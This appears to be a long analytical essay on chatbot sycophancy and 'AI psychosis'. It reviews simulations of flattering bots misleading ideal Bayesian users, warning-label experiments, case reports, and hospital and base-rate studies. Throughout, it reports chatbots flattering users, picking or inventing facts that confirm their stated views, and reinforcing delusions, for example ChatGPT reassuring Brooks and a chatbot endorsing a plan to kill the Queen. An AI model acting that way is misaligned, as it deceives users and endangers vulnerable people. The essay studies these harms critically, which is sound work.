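Carlsmith thinks it is up to each person to choose which of her possible selves to listen to. Hannah made only part of that choice, because the chatbot's questions strongly influenced which memories she dwelt on. A defender of idealization can call this a bad process because people should have more say in how they reflect. But that is a value judgement, and if Hannah were glad that the chatbot took the lead, she could reject it without being wrong about any fact.

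## Can agreement alone mislead a careful reasoner?

One explanation of the 2025 cases is that the people in them reasoned badly. Torres, for example, noticed that ChatGPT was flattering him and still believed its next story. If bad reasoning was all that went wrong, a more careful person could safely reflect with an agreeable chatbot. Several groups of researchers have examined this possibility with mathematical models, in which they can make the user's reasoning perfect and see how the chatbot's agreement affects her beliefs.

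### The loop between user and chatbot

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop between a user's beliefs and a chatbot's replies. (*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.) The chatbot's replies depend on everything in the conversation so far, so a belief the user expresses shifts the replies. Those replies then strengthen the belief, and the user expresses it more firmly in the next message. The researchers expect the loop to be most dangerous for people with certain mental health conditions, but they think subtler versions could affect anyone.

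They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both parts. Each conversation began with the user saying that her team hadn't invited her to lunch and that it felt intentional. The simulated users started with different degrees of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six manners, from feeding the paranoia to asking questions about it. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. More paranoid user messages tended to get more paranoid replies (coefficient 0.450), which in turn predicted more paranoia in the user's next message (0.374).

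Multiplying the two coefficients gives about 0.17, so an increase in the user's paranoia would come back to her through the chatbot at about a sixth of its original size. With only these two influences, the increase would soon fade. For paranoia to build up, it must also tend to persist on each side from one message to the next, or the researchers' instructions must keep pushing it up. Both sides were copies of GPT-4o-mini, so the simulation is evidence about how that model behaves, not about human minds, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge.

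Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in the chat logs of the 19 users Moore's team had studied. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer.

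However, the chatbot's earlier messages most strongly influenced its own later ones. They typically tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, and raised the odds for the user's next message by about half. This might help explain why ChatGPT kept reassuring Brooks when he asked whether he was deluded. It could have agreed with his latest doubt, but it stayed consistent with what it had been telling him for days.

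Mehta and colleagues could show only that one side's messages helped to predict the other's. A change of subject could have made both sides' messages more delusional even if neither influenced the other. An experiment would settle whether they did, but trying to induce delusions would be unethical. The labels also record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. And we can't tell from the logs whether a better reasoner would have escaped the delusions, because nobody knows how well these 19 people reasoned.

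### An ideal reasoner and a flattering bot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, invented a user with no human weaknesses at all. She is an ideal Bayesian, which means that she changes her confidence by exactly the amount each piece of evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source. She is trying to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the example they are, but she starts out at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

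1. The user states an opinion. She chooses it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot looks up two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards the falsehood.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial bot picks one of the two at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic bot reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
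4. The user updates her belief.

The bot responds only to her latest statement, with no plan to convince her of anything, so any lasting belief comes from the back-and-forth.

Chandra and colleagues first assumed that the user takes every reply for an honest report of a randomly chosen fact. They varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all in steps of 10%, simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level, and counted the users who at some point became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. With an impartial bot, hardly any did. The number was significantly higher when just one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became certain of the falsehood and the other half became certain of the truth, on equally poor grounds.

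The paper doesn't spell out the arithmetic behind this, but it follows from the settings. A fact that points towards the falsehood has a 3/5 chance of turning up if the falsehood is correct and a 2/5 chance if it isn't. The user should therefore multiply her odds on the falsehood by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5. A fact on the other side divides them by 1.5. After *n* more replies for the falsehood than against it,

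odds on the falsehood = 1.5ⁿ

Being 99% confident means odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹² is about 130, a lead of 12 replies, which isn't many in a conversation of 100 rounds, takes the user from 50% to just over 99%.

The bot makes such a lead likely because it turns small differences into larger ones. Suppose the user voices the falsehood first, and the bot supports it. She is now 60% confident of it, so she has a 60% chance of voicing it again, and if she does, the bot supports it again. That second supporting reply raises her confidence to 69%, and a third raises it to 77%. Across all possible sequences, a user whose first reply supports the falsehood becomes certain of it about 74% of the time. Once the falsehood is ahead by three replies, the figure is about 97%. The outcome depends almost entirely on the first few exchanges, even though they teach her nothing about vaccines.

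Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users, but always fewer than the sycophantic bot did. By a similar calculation, if every reply were random, about 23% of users would reach false certainty within 100 rounds, and agreement roughly doubles that share.

### Nothing but the truth

Stopping the bot from making things up only partly solved the problem in the simulation. In the second version, a sycophantic bot could report only true facts, but could choose which of the two to mention. Fewer users became certain of the falsehood, but the number still rose with sycophancy. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the number was significantly higher than with the impartial bot.

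The reason is again simple arithmetic, which the paper leaves out. When the user voices the falsehood, a fully sycophantic bot needs only one of two facts to support it. The chance that neither does is 3/5 × 3/5 = 36%, so the bot can find support in 64% of such rounds, while an impartial bot would report support in 40%. When she voices the truth, the sycophantic bot can support it in 84% of rounds, compared with 60% for the impartial one.

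Let *p* be her confidence in the truth, which is also how often she voices it. The chance that the next reply supports the truth is then

0.84*p* + 0.36(1 − *p*) = 0.36 + 0.48*p*

At 50%, this comes to exactly 60%, the same as with an impartial bot, so she starts no worse off. But the chance falls as her confidence in the truth falls, and it drops below one half when *p* is less than about 29%. Below that point, replies move her towards the falsehood on average, even though every reply is true and most of the facts in the world point the other way. If she gets three more replies favouring the falsehood than the truth, which can easily happen by chance, her confidence falls from 50% to 23%. In an endless conversation, about 15% of users would at some point become certain of the falsehood, compared with less than 1% of those who talked to an impartial bot.

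A user who has fallen well below 29% has reached a small-scale example of a spurious fixed point. More rounds with the same bot will usually make her more certain, so by the test of reflective stability she appears to have finished reflecting. If she switched to an impartial bot, 60% of its replies would support the truth, and she would need about 60 rounds on average to go from 99% certainty of the falsehood back to 50%. Unlike the man in the custody battle, she gives every objection its full weight, so her belief isn't self-sealing. Her reflection fails to correct it only because too few objections reach her.

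Real chatbots are not sycophantic in every reply. Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement of between 50% and 70% for leading models in 2025, which they treat as a rough guide. The point at which the conversation turns against the truth depends on this share, as the same arithmetic shows:

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Turning point if the bot may invent facts | Turning point if it may state only truths |
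|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none |
| 50% | 40% confidence in the truth | 8% |
| 70% | 46% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | 29% |

Limiting the bot to truths therefore helps a good deal. If fewer than about 42% of its replies are sycophantic, there is no turning point, and the evidence favours the truth on average whatever the user believes. Below that rate, sycophancy still causes more spirals because it prolongs runs of bad luck, but a user who kept talking would eventually recover.

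Two facts per round is too few to be realistic, however. There are thousands of true things to say about vaccines or about someone's family, and Hannah's chatbot had 30 years of Sundays to choose from. With ten facts per round, a sycophantic bot could find one that supports the falsehood 99.4% of the time. The turning point for a fully sycophantic bot would then rise from 29% to almost 50%, and it would mislead nearly as well as a bot that lies.

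### Users who know about the flattery

So far, the simulated user has done her calculations perfectly but wrongly assumed that a sycophantic bot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but not how often the bot is sycophantic. She starts with an open mind about how often this happens and estimates it during the conversation, together with the answer to her question.

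To see how this protects her, suppose she knows that half of the replies are sycophantic and that the sycophantic ones may be invented. If she voices the falsehood and the bot agrees, she should discount the reply heavily, because the bot would probably have agreed anyway. The reply multiplies her odds on the falsehood by only about 1.14. A reply that contradicts her can't be sycophantic, so it still divides those odds by the full 1.5. She would need a lead of 35 agreeing replies, instead of 12, to reach 99% confidence in the falsehood.

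Being informed protects users considerably. The trade publication PPC Land noted that the chart for informed users has a scale ending at 0.015, while the scale for naive users goes up to 0.6. The numbers are so small because of a general property of Bayesian reasoning. If a user starts at 50% and correctly models how her source behaves, the chance that she will ever be 99% confident of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. The informed user has to estimate how sycophantic the bot is, so this limit holds for her only on average across the levels she considers possible, and her chance may slightly exceed it at some of them.

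Even within those narrow bounds, informed users became certain of the falsehood significantly more often than with an impartial bot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the rate declined, because constant flattery is easy to detect. But a user who detects it can't learn much from the bot either. Her confidence stays close to 50%, which is the right response to an unreliable source.

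When the user was informed and the bot could state only truths, the number of spirals was again low, but it still rose with sycophancy. Oddly, informed users fared worse with a sycophantic bot restricted to truths than with one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them, and the numbers support this. If a fully sycophantic bot may invent facts, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right, and an informed user can ignore it. If it may state only truths, an informed user has good reason to keep listening, because its agreement is still some evidence. The bot would find a supporting fact 84% of the time if she were right and 64% of the time if she were wrong.

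They compare this with Bayesian persuasion, an idea from economics in which a prosecutor increases the number of convictions even though the judge knows what he is doing. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, she would convict nobody. The prosecutor orders a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. It flags 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them. She has made no mistake, and knowing the prosecutor's method doesn't help her, because a flag is evidence of guilt.

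The importance of the results for informed users is debatable. Most of the harm in the simulations comes from the user's false assumption about her source, although the title of Chandra and colleagues' paper suggests that even perfect reasoning offers little protection. Correcting the false assumption reduces her risk from as much as one half to about one in a hundred. Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases in risk add up, since even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a good argument about public health, but the reduction matters more to someone deciding whether to examine her own values with a chatbot, provided that she can reason as the informed user does.

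People probably can't discount a chatbot's agreement, or at least a warning doesn't get them to. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label. Throughout the conversation, a second group saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, a third saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with a sentence about the harm this does to relationships and well-being.

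Telling people only that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. Both warnings about agreement lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their rating of its objectivity by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. But the warnings did not make people significantly less convinced that they had been in the right, or significantly more willing to apologize or make amends. A small benefit remains possible, because the margins of error for the belief in being right extended to about 0.2 standard deviations. Even so, participants seem to have noticed that the chatbot was biased without discounting what it told them. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work partly through such feelings, which the ideal reasoner doesn't have.

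### Certainty without progress

This can happen even when a chatbot isn't trying to please anyone. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes a case in which a user offers a hypothesis and the chatbot gives her examples of what she would expect to see if the hypothesis were right. A helpful assistant might easily do this for someone who asked about her idea. The user again treats the examples as independent evidence.

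Let p(h) be her confidence in hypothesis h. She states a hypothesis h\*, chosen in proportion to her confidence, and the chatbot draws an example d from those that h\* predicts. Averaged over everything she might say and every example she might receive, her new confidence in h is

Σ_d p(h|d) × Σ_h\* p(d|h\*)p(h\*)

The second sum is the overall probability she already gave to seeing d. By Bayes' rule, p(h|d) is p(d|h)p(h) divided by that same probability, so that probability cancels. This leaves Σ_d p(d|h)p(h), which equals p(h). So on average, her belief in h doesn't change. The chatbot's examples come from her own expectations, so she can't learn anything about the world from them.

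Suppose a user is 60% confident of A and 40% confident of B, and each hypothesis predicts an example supporting it 60% of the time, as in the simulations about vaccines. The chance that she receives an example supporting A is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and receiving one raises her confidence in A to 69%. Otherwise, her confidence in A falls to 50%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 60%, the same as her initial confidence.

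But as the examples accumulate, each user's belief moves towards certainty in one direction or the other. Of 10,000 users who began 60% confident of A, about 6,000 would end up certain of A and 4,000 certain of B, regardless of which was true. Someone surveying the whole group would find the average opinion unchanged and might not notice that everyone had become certain for no reason.

This chatbot is milder than the one in the vaccine simulations, which always finds support for the opinion the user has just voiced. In those simulations, a user who is 60% confident of something is, on average, 61.5% confident after the next round, so even the group's average confidence moves further towards the side it was already on.

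Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis on 557 people with a version of a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave them three more numbers, and they guessed and rated again. After one more set, they gave a final answer. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people who see 2, 4, 6 think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. To them, 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm their guess, although it fits both rules.

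The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples:

| Examples from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Examples that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Examples that contradict the guess but fit the rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

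People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who talked to the ordinary chatbot. Most of them still didn't find it, but they became much less confident, which was appropriate because their guesses were wrong. Almost everyone who talked to the ordinary chatbot ended up with a wrong answer and slightly more confidence in it.

In a fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but had no instructions about examples. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, more than with the ordinary chatbot. The groups were small, so this difference may be chance, but it gives no sign that praise kept people from the answer. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise.

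Two details make the experiment less decisive than the headline comparison suggests. Whether examples fitted or contradicted people's guesses made no statistically significant difference to how often they found the rule, though it made a large difference to their confidence. Random numbers also helped twice as much as deliberate contradictions, which is puzzling. This is perhaps because an example like 2, 8, 14 contradicts "numbers that go up by two" but still fits "even numbers in increasing order", so participants could replace one narrow guess with another.

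Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. But their test allowed the discovery rates to differ by almost 12 percentage points, which is a very wide margin when the rates are 5.9% and 8.4%. More people also dropped out when they saw random numbers, with about 16% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Dropouts could hardly explain the main result, though. If a similar share gave no final answer and all of them would have failed, about a quarter of the random-number group would still have found the rule.

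### What the models leave out

The puzzle took about five minutes, and nobody had anything to lose by getting it wrong. People may hold political or moral convictions more firmly than a guess about three numbers, so a few convenient examples might change less. But they may also be more eager for support, and a chatbot may be more reluctant to contradict them. Batista and Griffiths consider both possibilities and don't know which is right.

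The vaccine simulations use one fixed question with two possible answers, so they can't represent how the question constantly changed in the reported cases. Brooks began with a remark about how people model the world and ended up discussing a threat to the world's payment systems, and each step gave ChatGPT something new to agree with. The simulations also leave out the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages, which was the strongest influence in the real logs.

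The outcome also depends heavily on how the user talks to the bot. In the simulations, she states an opinion in every round. If she only asked neutral questions, a sycophantic bot would have nothing to agree with. If she always defended the view she thought less likely, the bot would keep supporting that view, and her confidence would hover around 50%. This would protect her from false certainty, but she would never learn the truth. A careful person might well use some of these tactics, and might then do better than the ideal Bayesian, who calculates perfectly but never thinks about what to ask.

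The most important omission is everything outside the conversation. The simulated user has no books, friends or second chatbot. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, built a model that includes outside evidence. It describes how a user's confidence changes continuously over time. Let *x* be the logarithm of her odds on a false belief, so that *x* is zero at 50%, positive when she leans towards the falsehood and negative when she leans towards the truth. In the simplest case, where she has no prior lean either way, and leaving aside random fluctuations,

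rate of change of *x* = *ax* − *r*(eˣ − e⁻ˣ) − *E*

The middle term represents her natural tendency to return to being undecided, and *r* sets its strength. *E* is the strength of genuine evidence for the truth. The feedback *a* is how strongly the chatbot echoes her multiplied by how much she likes the flattery, so it is zero if either is zero.

Without outside evidence, her doubts return her to 50% if *a* is below 2*r*. If *a* is above 2*r*, her belief at 50% is unstable, like a ball on top of a hill, and rolls into one of two valleys, one on the side of the truth and the other on the side of the falsehood. More feedback makes both valleys deeper.

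With *r* at 0.5, raising *a* makes the delusion much harder to escape. When *a* is 1.5, a deluded user settles at about 83% confidence, and evidence with a strength of 0.33 is just enough to remove the false valley, so her belief moves to the truth. When *a* is 2, she settles at about 90%. The same evidence lowers her confidence only to about 88%, and if it stops, she returns to 90%. Freeing her takes a strength of about 0.9, nearly three times as much. In this model, someone can take good objections seriously, feel slightly less sure, and still drift back to the old belief once the objections stop, whereas one sufficiently strong push frees her for good.

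Ghosh and colleagues haven't fitted these quantities to data, so nobody knows how strong the feedback was for Brooks, or how strong Gemini's verdict on his theory was. The model also assumes that the evidence really comes from outside. If the chatbot selects evidence to suit the user, the evidence term changes sign along with her belief and becomes more feedback. Even genuine citations wouldn't help in that case. The researchers suggest testing a chatbot by asking it about an undecided question in several separate conversations, leaning slightly in a different direction each time. If its evidence changes to match each lean, it may be sycophantic. A user can run this test while she is still undecided, but if she is already certain, she would have to fake the doubt.

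## How much does the user's vulnerability explain?

The simulated users who became certain of falsehoods had no medical histories, but real users do, and those histories suggest another explanation of the 2025 cases. Long before chatbots existed, psychosis and mania often began in people who had seemed well. Perhaps the chatbot only supplied the theme of an illness that was coming anyway, or worsened one that had already begun. If so, AI-assisted reflection would be dangerous mainly for a small number of people, and everyone else could use it without much fear of developing delusions like Torres's.

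### Cause, trigger, amplifier and theme

People who say that a chatbot "caused" someone's psychosis may mean different things, depending on what they think would have happened without it:

| Part played by the chatbot | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|
| Cause | The person would have stayed well |
| Trigger | The person was prone to the illness, and something else might have set it off later |
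| Amplifier | The illness would have come anyway, but in a milder or shorter form |
| Theme | The same illness would have come, with delusions about something else |

Torous, the Boston psychiatrist who expected a wave of patients, has proposed a similar scheme with two colleagues. He told the Harvard Gazette that they call a chatbot a "catalyst" if it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them, a category that covers both causes and triggers. His example of an amplifier is a chatbot whose fake romance keeps a patient who had been managing his illness well awake all night. A "co-author" is a chatbot that helps develop a story in which the user takes risky actions. In 2021 a young man broke into Windsor Castle to kill the Queen after his chatbot "girlfriend" called the plan "very wise".

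People have had delusions about technology for at least two centuries. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, mention James Tilly Matthews, whose delusions, recorded in 1810, included the belief that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. They argue that "AI psychosis" is a poor category because a delusion's theme is little help in identifying the illness behind it. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all be convinced that their neighbours are spying on them, but each illness needs different treatment. A diagnosis based on the presence of AI would likewise group different illnesses together.

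But unlike an air loom, a chatbot really does talk to the patient. Torous points out that he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but he can't say that about a chatbot. A chatbot can also agree with the patient, so it may amplify a delusion as well as serve as its theme.

### Press reports and single patients

*Delusions by design?*, a preprint by Morrin's team, examines 17 cases taken from the news. The delusions fell into three groups: spiritual or messianic missions, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic attachment. The preprint concludes that chatbots may amplify delusions, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis. It leaves open whether chatbots can bring on psychosis in someone who isn't vulnerable.

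News reports can't establish how much the user's vulnerability explains, because they may leave out medical facts such as a relative's schizophrenia. The order of events is also hard to establish. Morrin's team suggests that people's existing vulnerabilities may have led them to seek out intense conversations with chatbots.

Doctors can ask their patients about such things. Pierre and colleagues report that Ms. A, the UCSF patient, took an antidepressant as well as the stimulant, had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and had long been prone to "magical thinking". She began using the chatbot after a 36-hour "sleep deficit" from being on call. They also name two warning signs in how people use chatbots: immersion (very long and absorbing use) and deification (treating the chatbot as a kind of higher being). In another case report, *Substance-induced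 manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

The best case against explaining these delusions by the user's vulnerability comes from Denmark. Klaus Munkholm and Søren Dinesen Østergaard's *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026) describes a man in his twenties with no drug use and no personal or family history of mental illness. He started using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then for advice on self-development. Within eight weeks he was severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them. Seven months after leaving hospital,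 he was well and had a full-time job.

Munkholm and Østergaard think the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It certainly shows that an unremarkable medical history doesn't guarantee safety. But bipolar disorder often first appears in a person's twenties, sometimes in families with no record of it, and seven good months don't rule it out. He may have had a vulnerability that nobody could have known about.

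### Searching hospital records

Studies of medical records start from all the patients of a hospital or region, so they don't depend on which stories reach a journalist. Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched more than 10 million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 on 53,974 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. The search terms "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings appeared in notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients.

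Eleven of the 38 patients had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. Another 32 seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard called the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, because staff had not systematically asked patients about chatbots. Harmful cases appeared more often in the notes over time, but he thought part of the increase came from greater awareness among staff. The study can't show what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot, and it misses anyone who never saw a psychiatrist.

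A larger study followed in October 2026. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, the opposite of Torous's experience. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Zachary Bergson and colleagues then examined the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there since December 2022. They searched the notes for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept the patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read what remained. The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes 73 patients in three groups:

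| Group | Patients | Share in their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Neutral chatbot use | 17 | 18% |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 29% |

The bottom row supports part of the rival explanation. Patients who had delusions about AI without any sign of using a chatbot were as numerous as those whose psychosis was linked to one. AI can therefore become the theme of a delusion, as the air loom did, without the patient talking to a chatbot.

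The raters also judged the chatbot's role for the 28 patients in the top row. They classed it as an amplifier for 18 and as the object of the delusions for about a fifth. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean account of the study, reports that it was a catalyst for only three.

Chatbots may mostly harm people who are already ill, but some of those people have never had a psychotic episode before. Of the 28 patients, 18 were amplifier cases, who had symptoms before the chatbot made them worse, and 17 were in their first episode, so at least seven were both. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because the experience is confusing and they are "hungry for answers", which a chatbot will provide at any hour.

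The high share of first episodes may have other explanations. Doctors probably take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have known for years, so they may be more likely to record a new patient's chatbot use. The raters also had to judge from these notes whether symptoms had begun before the chatbot use, with a rating system that nobody had clinically validated.

The timing of the cases provides a little evidence that the chatbot itself mattered. Of the 28 patients, 24 came to the hospital after OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after that date. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had read about the danger, so the increase doesn't show that GPT-4o caused it.

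The 28 patients made up 0.013% of the 215,712 patients. The true rate at Vanderbilt was at least that high, because doctors could only record cases that someone mentioned. The figure doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot, since the total includes people who never used one and people treated for different problems.

### What OpenAI's estimate counts

OpenAI can see conversations that never reach a doctor. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate corresponds to about 560,000 people a week.

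Many of them may have been well. OpenAI warns that a detection system has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of rare cases. Even an accurate system can therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 in a million users show such signs. A system that finds 180 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users will flag 680 people, or 0.07% of all users. Only about a quarter of those flagged will have shown the signs.

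The estimate could also miss some people with chatbot-reinforced delusions. Brooks wrote about mathematics and encryption, so a system designed to detect emergencies might not flag someone like him for days.

Above all, the estimate doesn't compare ChatGPT's users with people who don't use it. Some people will have psychosis or mania in any population of 800 million, and some of them will write to a chatbot about it.

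### How many cases would coincide by chance

A meta-analysis of studies published between 2002 and 2017 found that about 26.6 in every 100,000 adults of working age develop a psychotic disorder each year. If ChatGPT's users in October 2025 were typical of the people in those studies, and ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's health, the number of new cases among them in a year would be

800,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 213,000

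By coincidence alone, roughly 4,000 people a week would develop a first psychotic illness while using ChatGPT. With the 1.2 billion weekly users that ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports for November 2026, the yearly number would be about 320,000.

The true number could be quite different, because incidence varies several-fold between places and is higher among young people, who use chatbots heavily. According to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, use generative AI for mental health advice.

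Most of these 213,000 people would not resemble the reported cases, since someone who uses ChatGPT to write cover letters and then falls ill wouldn't be described as having "AI psychosis". People who are emotionally attached to the chatbot are a closer comparison. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened attachment. At the ordinary rate, about 320 of them would develop psychosis within a year. The Human Line Project had gathered 414 cases by 2026. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because not all of the 414 cases involved psychosis and the group can't have heard of every case. But we might expect about a few hundred cases even if chatbots made nobody ill.

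The same arithmetic weakens a common argument on the other side. Nielsen and Osler suggest that if chatbots could induce psychosis in healthy people, we might expect to see many more cases in clinics. Suppose that emotional attachment to a chatbot multiplied a person's risk of psychosis by ten. The 320 cases would become 3,200, and the total among all users would rise from 213,000 to about 216,000, a little over 1%. A clinic that normally saw 100 new patients a year would see one or two more. Torous could miss this increase even if chatbots were very dangerous to the people most absorbed in them.

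The psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about their friends and family and received 4,156 responses. From these, *In Search Of AI Psychosis* estimated the yearly incidence of AI psychosis at between 1 in 100,000 on a strict definition and 1 in 10,000 on a loose one. If the strict figure were right, and none of those people would otherwise have fallen ill, chatbots would be adding about 4% to the normal incidence of psychosis. But the estimate relies on readers judging second-hand what made someone ill, which is difficult even for a psychiatrist examining the patient.

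Coincidence can explain why a person fell ill while using a chatbot, but not what the chatbot then wrote. If the chatbot told a frightened man that he was right to be frightened, it may have made his illness worse even if it did not cause it. To find out, researchers need to know both what the chatbot wrote and the patient's condition beforehand. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, psychiatrists at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records.

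### Lopez's account: mania first

Adele Lopez, who has also studied chatbot personas, thinks that what people call AI psychosis is mostly mania. Lopez describes a range from hypomania, a milder state of elevated mood and energy, through full mania to psychosis brought on by mania. In Lopez's view, each step is far rarer than the one before, so most of the people affected would never become psychotic.

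The account starts from the psychiatric criteria for a manic episode, which include seven symptoms. A chatbot could encourage at least six of them:

- Flattery inflates the user's self-esteem.
- The urge to ask one more question cuts into sleep.
- A listener who never tires, and ends most replies with a question, keeps the user talking.
- Constant interest in new ideas encourages racing thoughts.
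- Praise for the user's plans leads to more activity.
- Bad advice makes that activity risky.

Only distractibility doesn't clearly fit. Lopez compares mania to a basin in a landscape. If enough of these pressures push a person towards the edge, he may fall in, and the mania then tends to sustain itself. On this account, delusions come mainly from believing the praise, because a person who thinks he is a genius needs other false beliefs to explain why he is one.

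The chatbot's replies change too. Lopez thinks much apparent sycophancy is closer to gullibility. A language model continues a conversation as its participants probably would, so if the user mentions a strange doctrine as an established fact, the replies begin to sound like a fellow believer's. Besides agreeing, they may then introduce other beliefs that such a person would hold.

This fits several of the cases well. Brooks slept little, and one psychiatrist saw signs of mania in his chat. The Danish student was manic, and Ms. A's doctors considered bipolar disorder. Østergaard similarly suspects that chatbots contribute to mania less by reinforcing false beliefs than by raising people's mood and self-esteem, keeping pace with their racing thoughts, fuelling hypersexuality, or reducing their sleep.

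But mania also makes people talk more, sleep less and take up grand projects. Someone who is becoming manic for other reasons might well spend all night with a chatbot, and the transcript would look just like the one Lopez's account predicts. The hospital records don't clearly support the account either. In the Danish study, delusions were the main problem for 11 patients and mania or a related state for fewer than five, although some of the delusions may have been part of a mania that the notes didn't emphasize. Lopez also gives no figures for how common each step is.

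In this account, vulnerability is still part of the explanation, but it is a matter of degree and changes with how much a person has slept. Lopez expects the effect to be mostly marginal, with the worst outcomes among people who were already prone to mania.

### Screening a few people or protecting everyone

If a vulnerable minority accounts for almost all the harm, the natural precaution is to screen people before they use AI to examine their values. The records suggest this would be difficult, because asking about earlier psychosis would have missed the 17 Vanderbilt patients in their first episode, as well as Ms. A and the Danish student.

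A broader questionnaire could ask about family history, drugs and sleep, but it would turn away many people who were in no danger. Suppose it identified 80% of those who would develop psychosis within a year, and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else. Of 100,000 people, about 27 would develop psychosis. The questionnaire would flag 21 of them, along with roughly 5,000 people who would have stayed well. We still wouldn't know which of the 21 a chatbot would have harmed.

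If Lopez is right, monitoring people during the process would be more useful than screening them beforehand. A person's risk could rise within a few nights, so a long reflection would need limits on its hours and regular days without AI. Hypomania would be a particular problem, because someone in that state may feel unusually clear about what he wants from life without having delusions, and may see no reason to wait until he has slept.

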